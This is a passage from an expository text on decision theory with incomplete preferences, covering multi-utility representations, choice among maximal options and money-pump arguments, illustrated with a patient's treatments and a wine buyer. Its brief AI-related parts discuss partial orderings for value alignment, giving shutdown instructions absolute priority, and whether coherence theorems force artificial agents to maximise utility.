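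The word "every" in the theorem depends on transitivity. Leonetti shows that if we drop transitivity and continuity but keep independence, the representation needs a family of sets of functions, and p ≽ q when each set contains at least one function on which p scores at least as high as q. In the simplest case there is only one set. Suppose Tomas considered a treatment at least as good as another whenever it scored at least as high on at least one of his formulas. He would then rank the gentle treatment as equal to both versions of the long treatment while preferring the improved version to the original. This is the complete but intransitive ranking that van Hees and colleagues found compatible with the premises of the small improvement argument.

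### In what sense the set is unique

Different sets of functions can represent the same preferences. Tomas could double one of his functions or add a constant to it, and no comparison would change. He could also add the average of the two functions to his set without changing the ordering, because any lottery that scores at least as high as another on both functions also does so on their average. The gentle treatment scores higher on the average, 12.825 to 11.9, but the treatments remain unranked because the original functions are still in the set.

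A set of utility functions can be expanded by adding every positive multiple of its functions, every function that differs from these by a constant, and every weighted average and limit of the resulting functions. Dubra and colleagues prove that two sets represent the same preferences if and only if they expand to the same set. The number of functions in a set is therefore a poor guide to how indecisive someone is. Adding a thousand averages of Tomas's two functions to his set, for example, would create no new gaps in his preferences.

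Some features of the preferences carry over to each function in the set. If Tomas always prefers more years at the same quality, no function in the set can fall as years increase. Leonetti proves a general version of this. But Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation*, points out that some conditions on the preferences as a whole do not carry over to each function. Suppose, for example, that a doctor treating twins uses one function that counts only the first twin's years and another that counts only the second's. Her ordering treats the twins alike, because swapping them in both options never changes a comparison, but each function ignores one of them.

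### Aumann's single function

Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither state a preference between two alternatives nor call them equally desirable. Leonetti traces the idea of using several functions to their book, though the book gives no details. Aumann (1962) gave the first developed theory in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*.

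Aumann thought that none of the axioms of utility theory described real people accurately, but that completeness was hard to accept even as a norm. Some decisions involve hypothetical situations that a person will never face, and she may feel unable to reach an honest verdict about them. Others are too complex for her to trust her intuition. She may also prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefer the lottery when the odds are reversed, but be unwilling to name the exact odds at which she would switch. Aumann doubted that rationality requires her to name them. The cocoa example seems the most persuasive of the three because the drinks are familiar and the choice is simple, so neither inexperience nor complexity explains her reluctance.

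Aumann showed that, under suitable conditions, someone with incomplete preferences over lotteries still has a utility function that gives lottery p a higher expected value than lottery q whenever she strictly prefers p to q. This is the one-way utility of the previous section with expected values added. Fixing its zero and unit does not make it unique.

Aumann (1964) corrected the paper in a note with the same title, reporting that Theorem B was false as stated. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preference order, as Tomas's two do. It also holds under either of two stronger versions of the Archimedean assumption, which is related to continuity and rules out infinitely large differences in value. Theorem C needed a corresponding change. A one-page note, *Another corrigendum to utility theory without the completeness axiom*, followed in 2019. Decision theorists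 still credit the 1962 paper with the idea of a single one-way function.

As with Irene's one-way utilities, maximising such a function always leads to a maximal option but may miss others. Evren (2012) points out in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* that the function also does not show where the gaps in the agent's preferences are.

Tomas can get a one-way function by adding his two scores, which gives the gentle treatment 25.65 and the long treatment 23.8. If he first multiplies years × quality by ten, the long treatment scores higher, with 149.8 against 147.15. Both sums preserve all his strict preferences, and his values give him no reason to choose one sum over the other, because the unit of each function is arbitrary.

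The full set of functions avoids this problem because it represents the gaps as well as the preferences. It also stays the same across menus, whereas the one-way function that Gorno and Monteiro use to pick out exactly the maximal options may have to change with the menu. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) describes Dubra and colleagues' theorem as a refinement of Aumann's result that replaces his single function with unanimity among several. Evren stresses a practical drawback of this change. Maximising one function is routine, but the representing set may be infinite even with finitely many prizes. Finding the maximal lotteries is then like finding the efficient outcomes for a society with infinitely many members.

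### Choosing with a set of functions

Tomas can use a set of utility functions to choose a treatment. One treatment beats another if it scores at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. He discards every treatment that another available treatment beats, and may choose any that remain. If all three treatments in the table are available, he discards the original long treatment. The improved long treatment and the gentle one are both maximal, and neither is optimal.

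A strict preference requires a higher score on at least one function, but not on every function. Suppose a fourth treatment offers 18 years at 75%. It ties with the gentle treatment on years × quality, at 13.5, but scores lower on the other function, at 10.125, so Tomas strictly prefers the gentle treatment. If he required a higher score on every function, he would wrongly keep the 18-year treatment as an option. Evren shows that the sets in the theorem typically contain functions that give two options equal scores even though one is strictly preferred. Maximising one function from the set can therefore lead to an option that is not maximal.

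Tomas's case illustrates Sen's point that people must often act without a full ranking. If Tomas insisted on an optimal treatment, he would have to refuse both the long and the gentle one. Suppose refusing would leave him two years at 70%. That option scores 1.4 and 0.98, which is worse than either treatment, so he would end up with his lowest-ranked option.

Accepting any maximal option differs from ordinary optimising only when no option is optimal. Suppose X is optimal and Y is maximal. Then X ≽ Y, and since X is not strictly preferred to Y, Y ≽ X as well. By transitivity, Y is at least as good as everything that X is at least as good as, which is every option available, so Y is optimal too.

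Sen also wants the theory to allow for preferences about the process of choosing, including who does the choosing. Tomas might prefer choosing the gentle treatment himself to getting it because his doctor insists. Sen thinks maximising can accommodate such preferences as well as unfinished judgements, but that the regularities in standard models of choice will need significant modification.

The gaps in Tomas's preferences break one of these regularities. If preferences are complete and two options are both acceptable choices from a menu, then adding more options leaves either both acceptable or neither. When only the original long and gentle treatments are available, both are acceptable to Tomas. Once the improved long treatment is added, the original long treatment is no longer acceptable, but the gentle one still can be. This is not irrational, because the new option is a better version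 of one of the old ones.

In *Higher-Order Decision Theory*, Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015) object to the utility functions, not the rule, because economists describe people as maximising a utility, even a multivalued one, when people do nothing like this in their actual decisions. They prefer to model directly which outcomes an agent finds acceptable in each situation. For an agent with a partial order, these can be the maximal outcomes, so the choices are the same. The objection has some force in Irene's case, where 49 and 60 are only bookkeeping, but less in Tomas's, because he reasons with his two formulas.

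### Does the rule give too little guidance?

Suppose another hospital offers 25 years at 70% quality. This scores higher than the gentle treatment on both of Tomas's functions, by 17.5 to 13.5 and by 12.25 to 12.15. If he also accepts a third function, years × quality³, the gentle treatment scores higher on that one, by 10.935 to 8.575, so it is maximal again. The range of years over which he has no preference now extends to about 31.9 instead of 24.8.

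Adding a function usually enlarges the set of maximal options in this way, because to beat another option, an option must then also do at least as well on the new function. A new function can remove a maximal option only if that option was tied with another on all the existing functions. For example, if Tomas had begun with years × quality alone, he would have been indifferent between the gentle treatment and 18 years at 75%, and adding the second function would have eliminated the 18-year treatment.

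If Tomas accepted years × qualityᵏ for every whole number k, he could never discard the gentle treatment in favour of a longer life at 70%, because for a large enough k the gentle treatment would score higher than even a thousand years at 70%. Critics can reasonably ask what use a rule is if it permits almost anything. A related worry arises in economics. In a simple model of investment, Karni and Vierø show that people with more incomplete preferences respond less to changes in securities prices and have portfolios that are harder to predict.

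This is a drawback for someone who wants to predict what Tomas will do, but a weaker objection to the rule as advice. The rule can give only as much guidance as Tomas's values contain. A single function would appear to give more only because someone had chosen for him how to trade length of life against quality. If he doesn't believe that a thousand years at 70% could be worse than fifteen at 90%, he should not accept the functions that imply it. Gray, in *Optimization and Maximization*, gives students an example in which someone cannot rank saving a human life against winning a sum of money or a slightly larger sum. Saving the life and winning the larger sum are both maximal. Most people would object to counting the money as an acceptable choice, but they are objecting to the judgement that the two are unranked, which is an input to the rule.

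Tomas can also narrow his set by making further judgements. Suppose he accepts all powers of quality from 1 to 2, including fractions. For treatments whose results are certain, the intermediate powers leave no more pairs unranked, because an option that is better than another at both ends of the range is also better in between. If he then decides that 22 years at 70% is better than the gentle treatment, he must give up every power above about 1.52. The original long treatment is still unranked against the gentle one, but his range of indecision now ends at 22 years instead of 24.8. He can keep narrowing the set as long as he has further judgements to make. If several treatments remain, a particular motive may settle the choice between them, as it does for the wine buyer in the next section.

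Evren describes a stricter rule that also excludes any option that loses to a lottery over the others. Suppose the menu consists of the long treatment, the gentle treatment and a compromise that offers 18 years at 76%. The compromise scores 13.68 and 10.40, so neither of the others beats it on both functions. But a coin toss between the long and gentle treatments does, with expected scores of 13.75 and 10.975. The stricter rule therefore excludes the compromise, which no weighted average of Tomas's two functions would have selected either. The rule is attractive if he can toss a coin and is willing to abide by the result. If he must pick one of the three treatments outright, the compromise remains maximal.

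## Choosing a wine: agents that decide by several values

When several maximal options remain, something other than the ordering has to settle the choice. Antunes, Faria and Coelho (2001), computer scientists in Lisbon, use an agent's values to settle it. In *Choice*, they claim that utility functions alone are an inadequate basis for choices that depend on qualitative features, such as choosing a wine or assembling a football team.

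A drinker who judges wines by qualitative features can still have a utility function. If she can rank every bottle on a list, numbers can represent her ranking, even if she struggles to describe what she likes about each one. The claim that she has no utility function is more plausible if she compares wines in several respects and has no fixed way of combining those comparisons.

### Beliefs, values and goals

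The Lisbon agents use an architecture called BVG, for beliefs, values and goals, which Antunes and Coelho (1999) introduced in *Decisions Based upon Multiple Values*. A value is a dimension along which an agent evaluates a situation, such as price or taste. They hold that values capture the agent's preferences and cannot be reduced to its beliefs, its goals or a combination of the two. An agent may know what a bottle costs and have the goal of serving wine with dinner but have no view on how much the cost matters.

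A BVG agent starts with a set of candidate goals, such as buying one of several bottles in a wine shop. It evaluates the candidates on each of its values, and a decision calculus turns these evaluations into a choice. It then feeds the consequences back into the decision mechanism, so a disappointing bottle can affect what it buys next time.

An agent that scores options on several dimensions can still have a utility function. If the calculus always multiplied the scores by the same weights and added them up, the total would be that function, and the agent's preferences would be complete. The agent departs from the orthodox theory only if it combines its values in different ways on different occasions, or leaves some candidates unranked.

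*Choice* also proposes that values should guide which goals an agent adopts from other agents. A shopper that values low prices might adopt another agent's goal of finding a wine sale but ignore its goal of collecting rare vintages. The Lisbon group wrote rules for adopting goals and traced how goals spread through a simulated society of simple agents. One reason for the work was to give agents the right degree of autonomy. Antunes and Coelho explain in *Redesigning the Agents' Decision Machinery* (2000) that agents with too much autonomy pursue their own goals instead of the user's, while agents with too little depend on the user for every choice.

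Antunes, Nunes and Coelho (2014), in *The Geometry of Desire*, later looked for the source of goals in imitation and rivalry, following the theorist René Girard. On Girard's account, a diner may want an expensive Barolo mainly because someone she admires has ordered one. The project's early experiments exposed a difficulty with copying. A policy may earn high rewards because of the setting it is used in, so an agent that adopts it elsewhere may do badly.

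### Four wines

Clara is buying one bottle to go with grilled trout. She scores the four wines in the shop from 0 to 10 on each of three values, giving cheaper bottles a higher score for price.

| Wine | Price | Taste | Fit with the trout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merlot | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| House red | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Pinot noir | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Muscadet | 6 | 4 | 9 |

Clara ranks wines as Tomas ranked treatments, so she considers one at least as good as another exactly when it scores at least as high on all three values. She strictly prefers the Merlot to the house red, which costs the same and goes just as badly with trout but tastes worse. She cannot rank any other pair, so discarding the house red leaves her with three maximal wines.

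She is trying to save money, so she takes the Merlot. Her brother Daniel agrees with all her scores and also discards the house red, but he wants a really good wine, so he takes the Pinot noir. A third buyer who cared most about the food would take the Muscadet. None of these choices is a mistake, but buying the house red would be a mistake for any of them.

It matters that the motive comes in second. If Clara had looked only at price from the start, the Merlot and the house red would have tied, and she might have bought the worse one.

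Her ordering is also very cautious, because no gain on one value can make up for a loss on another. But Clara would surely accept a bottle that tasted very slightly worse if it were half the price and perfect with trout. She can add judgements like this by narrowing her set of functions, as Tomas did.

### How a motive changes an ordering

Orthodox theory takes an agent's basic preferences as given. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, derive them from the properties the agent is focusing on, which they call motivationally salient. For example, someone who has had gallstones may rank foods by whether they are healthy and no longer care whether they taste rich.

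The set of salient properties, M, is the agent's motivational state. A single weighing relation, written ≥, ranks combinations of properties and determines her preferences in every state. She weakly prefers x to y in state M exactly when the salient properties of x rank at least as high as the salient properties of y:

x ≽ y in state M if and only if {P in M : x has P} ≥ {P in M : y has P}.

Dietrich and List illustrate this with four cakes, each either sweet or plain and either healthy or unhealthy. Their weighing relation ranks sweet and healthy together first, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. The agent's ranking of the cakes depends on which properties are salient.

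| Salient properties | Ranking of the cakes |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | sweet healthy ≻ plain healthy ≻ sweet unhealthy ≻ plain unhealthy |
| Sweetness only | sweet healthy ~ sweet unhealthy ≻ plain healthy ~ plain unhealthy |
| Health only | sweet healthy ~ plain healthy ≻ sweet unhealthy ~ plain unhealthy |
| Neither | all four tied |

When the agent's attention moves from sweetness to health, her preference switches from the sweet, unhealthy cake to the plain, healthy one, but her weighing relation stays the same.

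Dietrich and List defend their definition with two axioms. First, an agent is indifferent between options that have the same salient properties. Second, if a further property becomes salient and neither of two options has it, her preference between them does not change. So the theory rules out some changes of mind. For example, if Clara starts to care whether a wine is organic, and neither the Merlot nor the Pinot noir is, that cannot reverse her preference between them.

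The cake eater has complete preferences in every state, and Dietrich and List concentrate on agents like her. But they add that gaps in the weighing relation can lead to gaps in preferences. Suppose the relation did not rank sweetness alone against health alone. The agent could not then rank the sweet unhealthy cake against the plain healthy one when both properties were salient, but she could when only one was. This seems a good model of Clara's choice, since she cannot rank the Merlot against the Pinot noir when she considers all three values but can when she thinks only about saving money.

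The model does not explain why a property becomes salient, which is a question for psychology. Sometimes attention to one property makes an agent overlook another. Dietrich and List mention Richard Titmuss's comparison of paid blood donation in the United States with voluntary donation in Britain, which suggested that people who attend to a payment may lose sight of the good they are doing. A motive can therefore settle a choice by making the agent forget something she cares about, which is another reason to discard the dominated options first.

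### Committing and picking

Sometimes no motive stands out, and philosophers disagree about what an agent does then. Chang holds that the options in such a case can be on a par, and that the agent can commit herself to one of them. By putting her will behind that option, she gives herself a new reason to choose it, which can make it the better choice for her. Irene could commit herself to music and from then on have more reason to play the clarinet than to practise law. Chang thinks that commitments can do this only when the reasons the options themselves provide don't settle the choice, so Clara could not make the house red a better choice than the Merlot by committing herself to it.

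On the rival view, Irene merely picks. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing in 1977. A shopper who takes one of several identical cans of soup is picking, because she has a reason to take a can but no reason to take that one. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser had ties in mind, but the idea extends to gaps. Raz held a similar view. He thought that reasons often leave several options eligible and that the will then selects one without adding a further reason.

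The two views differ over whether Irene's choice changes her ordering. If she commits herself to music, she now ranks it above law, and may still prefer it after a raise at the law firm that would once have left her undecided. If she merely picks music, neither career ranks above the other, and she could switch to law tomorrow without contradicting herself. People who have settled on a career do tend to stick with it, as Chang's view would suggest. But habit and the cost of retraining would have the same effect, so this is weak evidence that commitments create reasons.

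Chang has a harder problem explaining why Irene commits herself to music and not to law. If she has a reason, her reasons had not run out, but if she has none, the commitment itself looks like a pick. Chang's defenders can accept this and still insist that the commitment makes a difference afterwards, much as a promise binds someone who had no particular reason to make it.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, agrees with Chang that people can often form a preference by deliberating, without learning any new facts. Wang also thinks that the stakes affect whether picking is appropriate. Picking seems fine for someone choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but wrong for Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to decide whether to join the Free French or stay with his elderly mother. Buying a wine is more like planning a holiday, so if Clara had no particular motive,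 she could reasonably toss a coin.

### Do motives supply hidden weights?

If a motive always settles the choice, a critic can say that Clara had weights all along. When she takes the Merlot, she acts as if price counted for much more than taste or fit. With weights of 0.7 for price, 0.2 for taste and 0.1 for fit, the Merlot scores 7.5, the house red 7.1, the Muscadet 5.9 and the Pinot noir 4.4. These totals are a utility function, which is highest for the wine she bought.

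For a single choice, such a function always exists if the agent chooses a maximal option from a finite menu. It can assign the highest number to the wine Clara chose and to any wine she ranks as equal to it, then number the others in any way that respects her strict preferences and ties. This works because she strictly prefers no other wine to the one she chose. So one purchase cannot show that Clara's preferences have a gap, just as one trip to the museum could not show this about Nora's.

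It does not follow that she has weights. Suppose the shop also sells a rosé that scores 5 on every value. This wine is maximal, because each of the others scores below 5 on something. But like Tomas's compromise treatment, it never has the highest weighted average. The Merlot, the Pinot noir and the Muscadet average 6 on price, 6 on taste and about 5.3 on fit, so under any weights at least one of them has a weighted average above 5. A buyer might still take the rosé because it has no serious fault. One could represent her choice with a utility function based on each wine's lowest score, but not with a weighted sum.

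The critic's description can also fit a long series of choices. If Clara always chooses by price and breaks ties by the other values in a fixed order, one utility function fits all her purchases from any finite stock of wines. Her behaviour would then not reveal a gap, although she might sincerely deny that being cheap makes the Merlot better overall. Whether she has a gap would depend on whether a preference is a judgement or a pattern of choice.

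A single function cannot describe Clara's choices when her motive changes with the menu. Suppose she discards the dominated wines and then chooses by the value on which the remaining wines differ most. On the original menu of four, the maximal wines differ most in fit, which runs from 2 to 9, so she takes the Muscadet. If both cheap reds sell out, the remaining wines differ most in taste, which runs from 4 to 9, so she takes the Pinot noir. Her choice between the Muscadet and the Pinot noir has reversed because the shop ran out of two wines she wasn't going to buy.

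A utility function could allow both choices only by giving the Muscadet and the Pinot noir the same number. We can test for such a tie with a small improvement. Suppose that, when only these two wines are left, the Muscadet scores 4.2 on taste instead of 4. Taste still has the widest spread, so Clara still takes the Pinot noir. A utility function would then have to meet three conditions:

- u(Muscadet) ≥ u(Pinot noir), because she took the Muscadet from the full menu.
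- u(improved Muscadet) > u(Muscadet), because she prefers the improved wine.
- u(Pinot noir) ≥ u(improved Muscadet), because she took the Pinot noir from the smaller menu.

Together these imply that u(Muscadet) > u(Muscadet), so no function meets them all. Yet Clara chose a maximal wine each time. Her rule may not be a wise one, and when she chooses between the three maximal wines two at a time it leads her in a circle: she takes the Merlot over the Pinot noir, the Pinot noir over the Muscadet, and the Muscadet over the Merlot. (Whether someone could exploit choices like these is the subject of the next section.)

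Choices at different times can also be impossible to fit with a single utility function, even when the menu hardly changes. One evening, after going through her bank statement, Clara takes the Merlot even though the Pinot noir is slightly discounted. A week later she has just as much money, but she has been reading about Burgundy, and she takes the Pinot noir at full price. If a single utility function fit both choices, the Merlot would have at least as much utility as the discounted Pinot noir, and the full-price Pinot noir at least as much as the Merlot. The full-price Pinot noir would then have at least as much utility as the discounted one, but Clara prefers the discount.

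The critic can reply that Clara had a different utility function on each evening. This is coherent, and may be natural to say about someone whose tastes have really changed. Alternatively, the critic can count "Merlot when thinking about money" and "Merlot when thinking about Burgundy" as different outcomes. Dietrich and List's theory gives a more constrained version of this reply. If there are finitely many combinations of properties and the weighing relation is complete and transitive, we can give each combination a number and use these numbers to score every option in every motivational state. But the resulting function depends on both the wine and the motive, so it does not give each wine a single place in Clara's ranking. And without constraints like their two axioms, the critic could fit any behaviour by inventing a new motive for every purchase.

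So the objection works against an agent whose motives always combine her values in the same way, but not against one whose motives vary. But a change of mind doesn't always indicate a gap, since Clara might have been indifferent or misread a label. Reversals that persist when an option is slightly improved are better evidence, though even these could come from a change in taste.

### Machines that leave options unranked

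Designers of artificial agents face a practical version of this question, because most machine learning systems have a function to maximise. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not use objective functions in the strict mathematical sense. He started from theorems in population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes and levels of well-being. Several principles that each seem compelling together imply a cycle of populations, each better than the one before, so no complete and transitive ordering can satisfy them all. He suggested using a partial ordering, which can leave two populations unranked when ranking them would violate a principle.

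He also proved that the comparisons required by at least two of the principles must be left open. Suppose three principles require B to be at least as good as A, C to be at least as good as B, and A to be better than C. If only the comparison between A and C were left open, the other two would still imply that C is at least as good as A, so the pair would be ranked after all, contrary to the third principle.

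Eckersley thought the greatest difficulty was deciding what a machine should do with unranked options. It could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, search for a clearly better action, treat the options as equally good or, if it were very capable, do research to break the tie. He considered none of these ideal. Doing nothing can be worse than either option, as it would have been for Tomas. If the machine treats unranked options as equally good, a trivial improvement to one of them will make the machine choose it.

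Wang argues that current AI agents cannot even identify such cases. Engineers often combine several objectives into a weighted sum, which assumes completeness. A self-driving car, for instance, may choose its path by a single cost function that covers safety, comfort, progress and energy use. The main alternative, Pareto optimisation, keeps every option that cannot be improved on one objective without a loss on another. In Clara's shop, it would keep the same three wines that she did.

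Wang points out that Pareto optimisation does not distinguish a gap from a clear preference or a tie. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be Pareto optimal, although nobody should find that choice hard. Two baskets of fruit can both be Pareto optimal for a consumer who is indifferent between them. This is a good objection to treating raw scores as the whole of an agent's values, and it also applies to Clara's cautious ordering. The objection is weaker against an agent with a better set of utility functions, which could all rank preventing the Holocaust above the cake and all give the two baskets the same number. Wang accepts that the problem may be solvable and explores an ensemble-based solution.

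Wang expects a second problem to be harder. Even a machine that recognised a hard choice could probably only pick, because it could not change its own objectives through deliberation as a person can. Wang is less sure that this is a defect, since the benefits and risks of letting machines revise their objectives are unclear.

Gaps in people's preferences also matter when a machine learns what they want. Developers often train language models on human judgements about pairs of answers, and the person judging usually has to choose one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that if someone must choose between options that are incomparable to her, the machine will model her as less than fully rational. She may choose at random and so reverse her choice when she sees the same pair again. They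 conclude that the model of her preferences must drop the assumption of completeness.

But Benavoli and colleagues do not want gaps everywhere. They propose that an instruction to shut down should have absolute priority over the machine's other tasks, so that no amount of success at those tasks could outweigh it. Irene's lexicographic ranking gave the quality of the work the same priority over salary.

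## A chain of trades: can an agent with preference gaps be led to a loss?

A shopkeeper could make money from Clara's habit of choosing between two wines by the value on which they differ most. The habit leads her in a circle from the Merlot to the Muscadet, then to the Pinot noir, and back to the Merlot. If she starts with the Merlot and the shopkeeper charges ten cents for each swap, after three swaps she has the Merlot back and is thirty cents poorer, and he can repeat the same trades.

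Philosophers call someone in this position a money pump. The usual lesson is that strict preferences should not run in a circle, but Clara's don't, because she ranks none of the three wines against the others. She could drop the habit and keep her preference gaps. It is harder to say whether the gaps alone expose her to a loss.

### Two permitted trades

Suppose Clara has bought the Pinot noir and knows that the shopkeeper will make her two offers:

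1. She can swap the Pinot noir for the Muscadet.
2. If she does, she can then swap the Muscadet for the Pinot noir by paying a dollar.

She has no preference between the two wines, so she may accept the first offer. Paying a dollar makes the Pinot noir slightly worse on price, but it still tastes better than the Muscadet and still goes less well with the trout. So she has no preference between the Muscadet and the Pinot noir less a dollar, and she may accept the second offer too. She would then have the bottle she started with and a dollar less, which she considers strictly worse than what she had at the start.

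If Clara were indifferent between the wines, a dollar would break the tie, and she would refuse the second offer. In a chain of any length, if each swap brings her something at least as good as what she gives up, transitivity guarantees that she ends with something at least as good as what she had at the start. With preference gaps she has no such guarantee, because "not worse than" is not transitive. The Muscadet is not worse than the Pinot noir, and the Pinot noir less a dollar is not worse than the Muscadet, but the Pinot noir less a dollar is worse than the Pinot noir.

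The economist Michael Mandler uses this contrast to tell indifference and incompleteness apart in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade* (2009). He defines both from an agent's strict preferences, in a way that identifies which sequences of trades are rational. Trades between indifferent options never lead the agent to an inferior outcome, but trades between options she has not ranked can. Mandler finds that behaviour cannot differ between the two in one-shot choices.

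### Is the loss forced?

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses sequences of trades to defend completeness in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He requires a money-pump argument to show that an otherwise rational agent would pay for something she could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what offers she would face. If she didn't know, her loss might only show that the person offering the trades knew more than she did. Gustafsson thinks it doesn't matter that few people will ever face such offers, because whether someone's preferences are rational can't depend on luck.

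Clara's two offers don't yet make a good argument of this kind, because her preferences permit each swap but require neither. She might keep the Pinot noir, or she might take the Muscadet and stop there, in which case the shopkeeper has only exchanged one bottle for another. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing and agrees that it is an implausible way to exploit anyone.

If Clara's preferences forced her to take a loss, she could not follow them and keep her money. But if they only permit a loss, some further rule might exclude the bad sequences of choices that they allow.

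Gustafsson therefore tries to turn the permitted loss into a forced one. If Clara makes both swaps, she has knowingly paid for what she could have kept for free, which he considers irrational. He argues that if her beliefs and preferences are rational, at least one of the swaps must be a mistake. He rules out the later one because by then the Pinot noir is no longer available without a fee, and he holds that only the options still open should bear on a choice, a principle he calls decision-tree separability. So the mistake was to accept the Muscadet. Since the rationality of a choice cannot depend on what she actually does afterwards, this was a mistake even if she would have kept the Muscadet.

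This gives him a principle of precaution. Clara should not give up an option if she would then have to choose between a worse version of it and something she does not prefer to that worse version. If she follows this principle, she keeps the Pinot noir and is safe from the two offers above, but not from the next four. Clara again starts with the Pinot noir, and the shopkeeper leaves as soon as she accepts an offer.

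| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pinot noir, a dollar poorer | offer 2 |
| 2 | Pinot noir, two dollars poorer | offer 3 |
| 3 | Muscadet | offer 4 |
| 4 | Muscadet, a dollar poorer | Pinot noir |

Clara works backwards. At offer 4 she has no preference between the Pinot noir and the Muscadet less a dollar, so she might take either. If she declines offer 3, she could therefore end up with the Muscadet less a dollar, which is worse than the free Muscadet she would get by accepting, and she could not end up with anything she prefers to the free Muscadet. Precaution requires her to accept offer 3. At offer 2 she is then effectively choosing between the Pinot noir less two dollars and the Muscadet, and she might take either. So if she declines offer 1, she risks paying two dollars for the Pinot noir instead of one, with no chance of getting anything she prefers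 to the Pinot noir less a dollar. She must therefore accept offer 1 and pay a dollar to keep her own bottle, although she could have kept it for nothing by declining all four offers.

Gustafsson adds that if the gaps persist through small changes in money, the shopkeeper can extend the sequence backwards and charge a large sum.

The conclusion is hard to accept because Clara can decline every offer without acting against any preference. She pays only because she cannot count on herself to refuse, at offer 4, to buy a wine she has just turned down for free. Gustafsson considers an agent who is certain how she will choose in such cases, and replies that his argument for precaution assumes nothing about what she believes. The argument would fail if her past choices, or a settled rule for breaking ties, could make a later choice irrational. Decision-tree separability rules this out, so the argument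 depends mainly on that principle.

To succeed, the argument must also meet an objection from Bales and colleagues that finite minds cannot hold preferences over infinitely many outcomes. Gustafsson replies that a preference is a disposition to reach a ranking if one compared the options. A calculator does not store every sum, but it has a procedure for adding any two numbers it receives. This is a fair reply to the point about storage, but it does not show that Clara has a procedure for ranking every pair of wines.

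### Keeping what one has

Clara can avoid the loss by following a simple rule:

*Keep what you have unless you strictly prefer the alternative.*

She does not prefer the Muscadet to the Pinot noir, so she declines the swap and never hears the second offer. The rule also gets her through the sequence of four, because each offer is either worse than the Pinot noir or unranked against it. More generally, an agent who follows the rule moves only to things she strictly prefers, so by transitivity she can never end up with something worse than she started with. (Truman Bewley's inertia assumption, which comes up with the urn of unknown composition, is a rule of this kind.)

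The rule makes the outcome depend on where she starts. If Clara had bought the Muscadet first, she would keep it, although her values are the same. She also can't use the rule to choose when her basket is empty. These drawbacks seem tolerable if one accepts that her values leave the choice open.

Missed gains are a more serious problem. Suppose Clara has the Pinot noir and can swap it for the Muscadet, then swap back and receive a dollar. If she considers one swap at a time, she declines the first because she does not prefer the Muscadet, and so misses the dollar. To avoid this, she would have to look ahead and compare keeping the Pinot noir with what both swaps together could bring her.

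### Remembering what one turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a different rule in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023):

*If you previously turned down some option, do not choose anything you consider strictly worse than it.*

Clara may now swap the Pinot noir for the Muscadet, but if she does, she may not then pay a dollar to swap back. She ends up with one wine or the other at no cost. In the sequence of four offers, the rule stops her from paying at offer 4 for the Muscadet she turned down for free at offer 3, so declining offer 3 is safe. The rule also stops her from paying two dollars at offer 2 after refusing to pay one at offer 1. The outcomes she feared can no longer occur, so she has no precautionary reason to accept offer 1.

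Thornley shows that the rule never requires an agent to act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers will come, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose the rule did require this of Clara. It would have to rule out some option X because X is worse than the Pinot noir she gave up, and leave her only Y, although she prefers X to Y. By transitivity, Y would also be worse than the Pinot noir. But then everything she could get by giving up the Pinot noir would be worse than keeping it, so she would have foreseen this and kept the wine.

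The drawback of this rule is that the past affects what she may choose. Suppose Daniel was given a Muscadet, while Clara got hers by giving up a Pinot noir. They have the same preferences about wine, and the shopkeeper offers each of them a Pinot noir in exchange for the Muscadet and a dollar. Daniel may accept, but the rule forbids Clara to. This violates decision-tree separability, and Gustafsson would say that the Pinot noir she gave up is a sunk cost that should no longer matter to her.

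The comparison with sunk costs is not quite fair. Someone who sits through a bad film because she has paid for the ticket does something she thinks is worse than leaving. Clara uses her history only to settle a choice that her preferences leave open, so she doesn't choose anything she thinks is worse. Gustafsson can still ask why she should care that she once had the Pinot noir, now that it is gone. The best answer seems to be that she can reasonably care about not wasting a dollar over the whole afternoon, but someone who thinks that only the remaining options matter will not accept it.

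Thornley needs less than this, because his target is a claim about how advanced artificial agents will behave. Writers on AI safety have often claimed that certain theorems show an agent must maximise expected utility or risk following a strategy that is worse for it than another available one. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none shows this. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage are not about such strategies. The complete class theorem, which concerns policies that no other policy beats, assumes that preferences are complete. (Sure-loss arguments about betting, covered in the next section, constrain beliefs instead.) If an artificial agent can have gaps and follow Thornley's rule, avoiding losses gives it no reason to complete its preferences. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity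 all assume completeness, so they do not show that an agent with gaps must satisfy those axioms either.

Sami Petersen extends this approach in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) with a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, which applies to whole plans. At each point the agent considers the plans that are acceptable among those still open to her, and rules out any that are strictly worse than a plan that was available earlier. With the original two offers, Clara can plan to keep the Pinot noir, take the Muscadet, or swap twice and lose a dollar. The last plan is worse than the first, so she never follows it. If she instead gains a dollar on the second swap, keeping the Pinot noir is worse than swapping twice, so she ends up with either the Muscadet or the Pinot noir plus a dollar.

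Petersen proves that an agent who follows this rule and knows what choices lie ahead never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Her preferences must be Suzumura consistent but need not be transitive. The result also holds when she is uncertain about future events, if she works backwards from her later choices or if the probability of each event does not depend on what she plans to do after it.

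### Does the rule fill the gaps?

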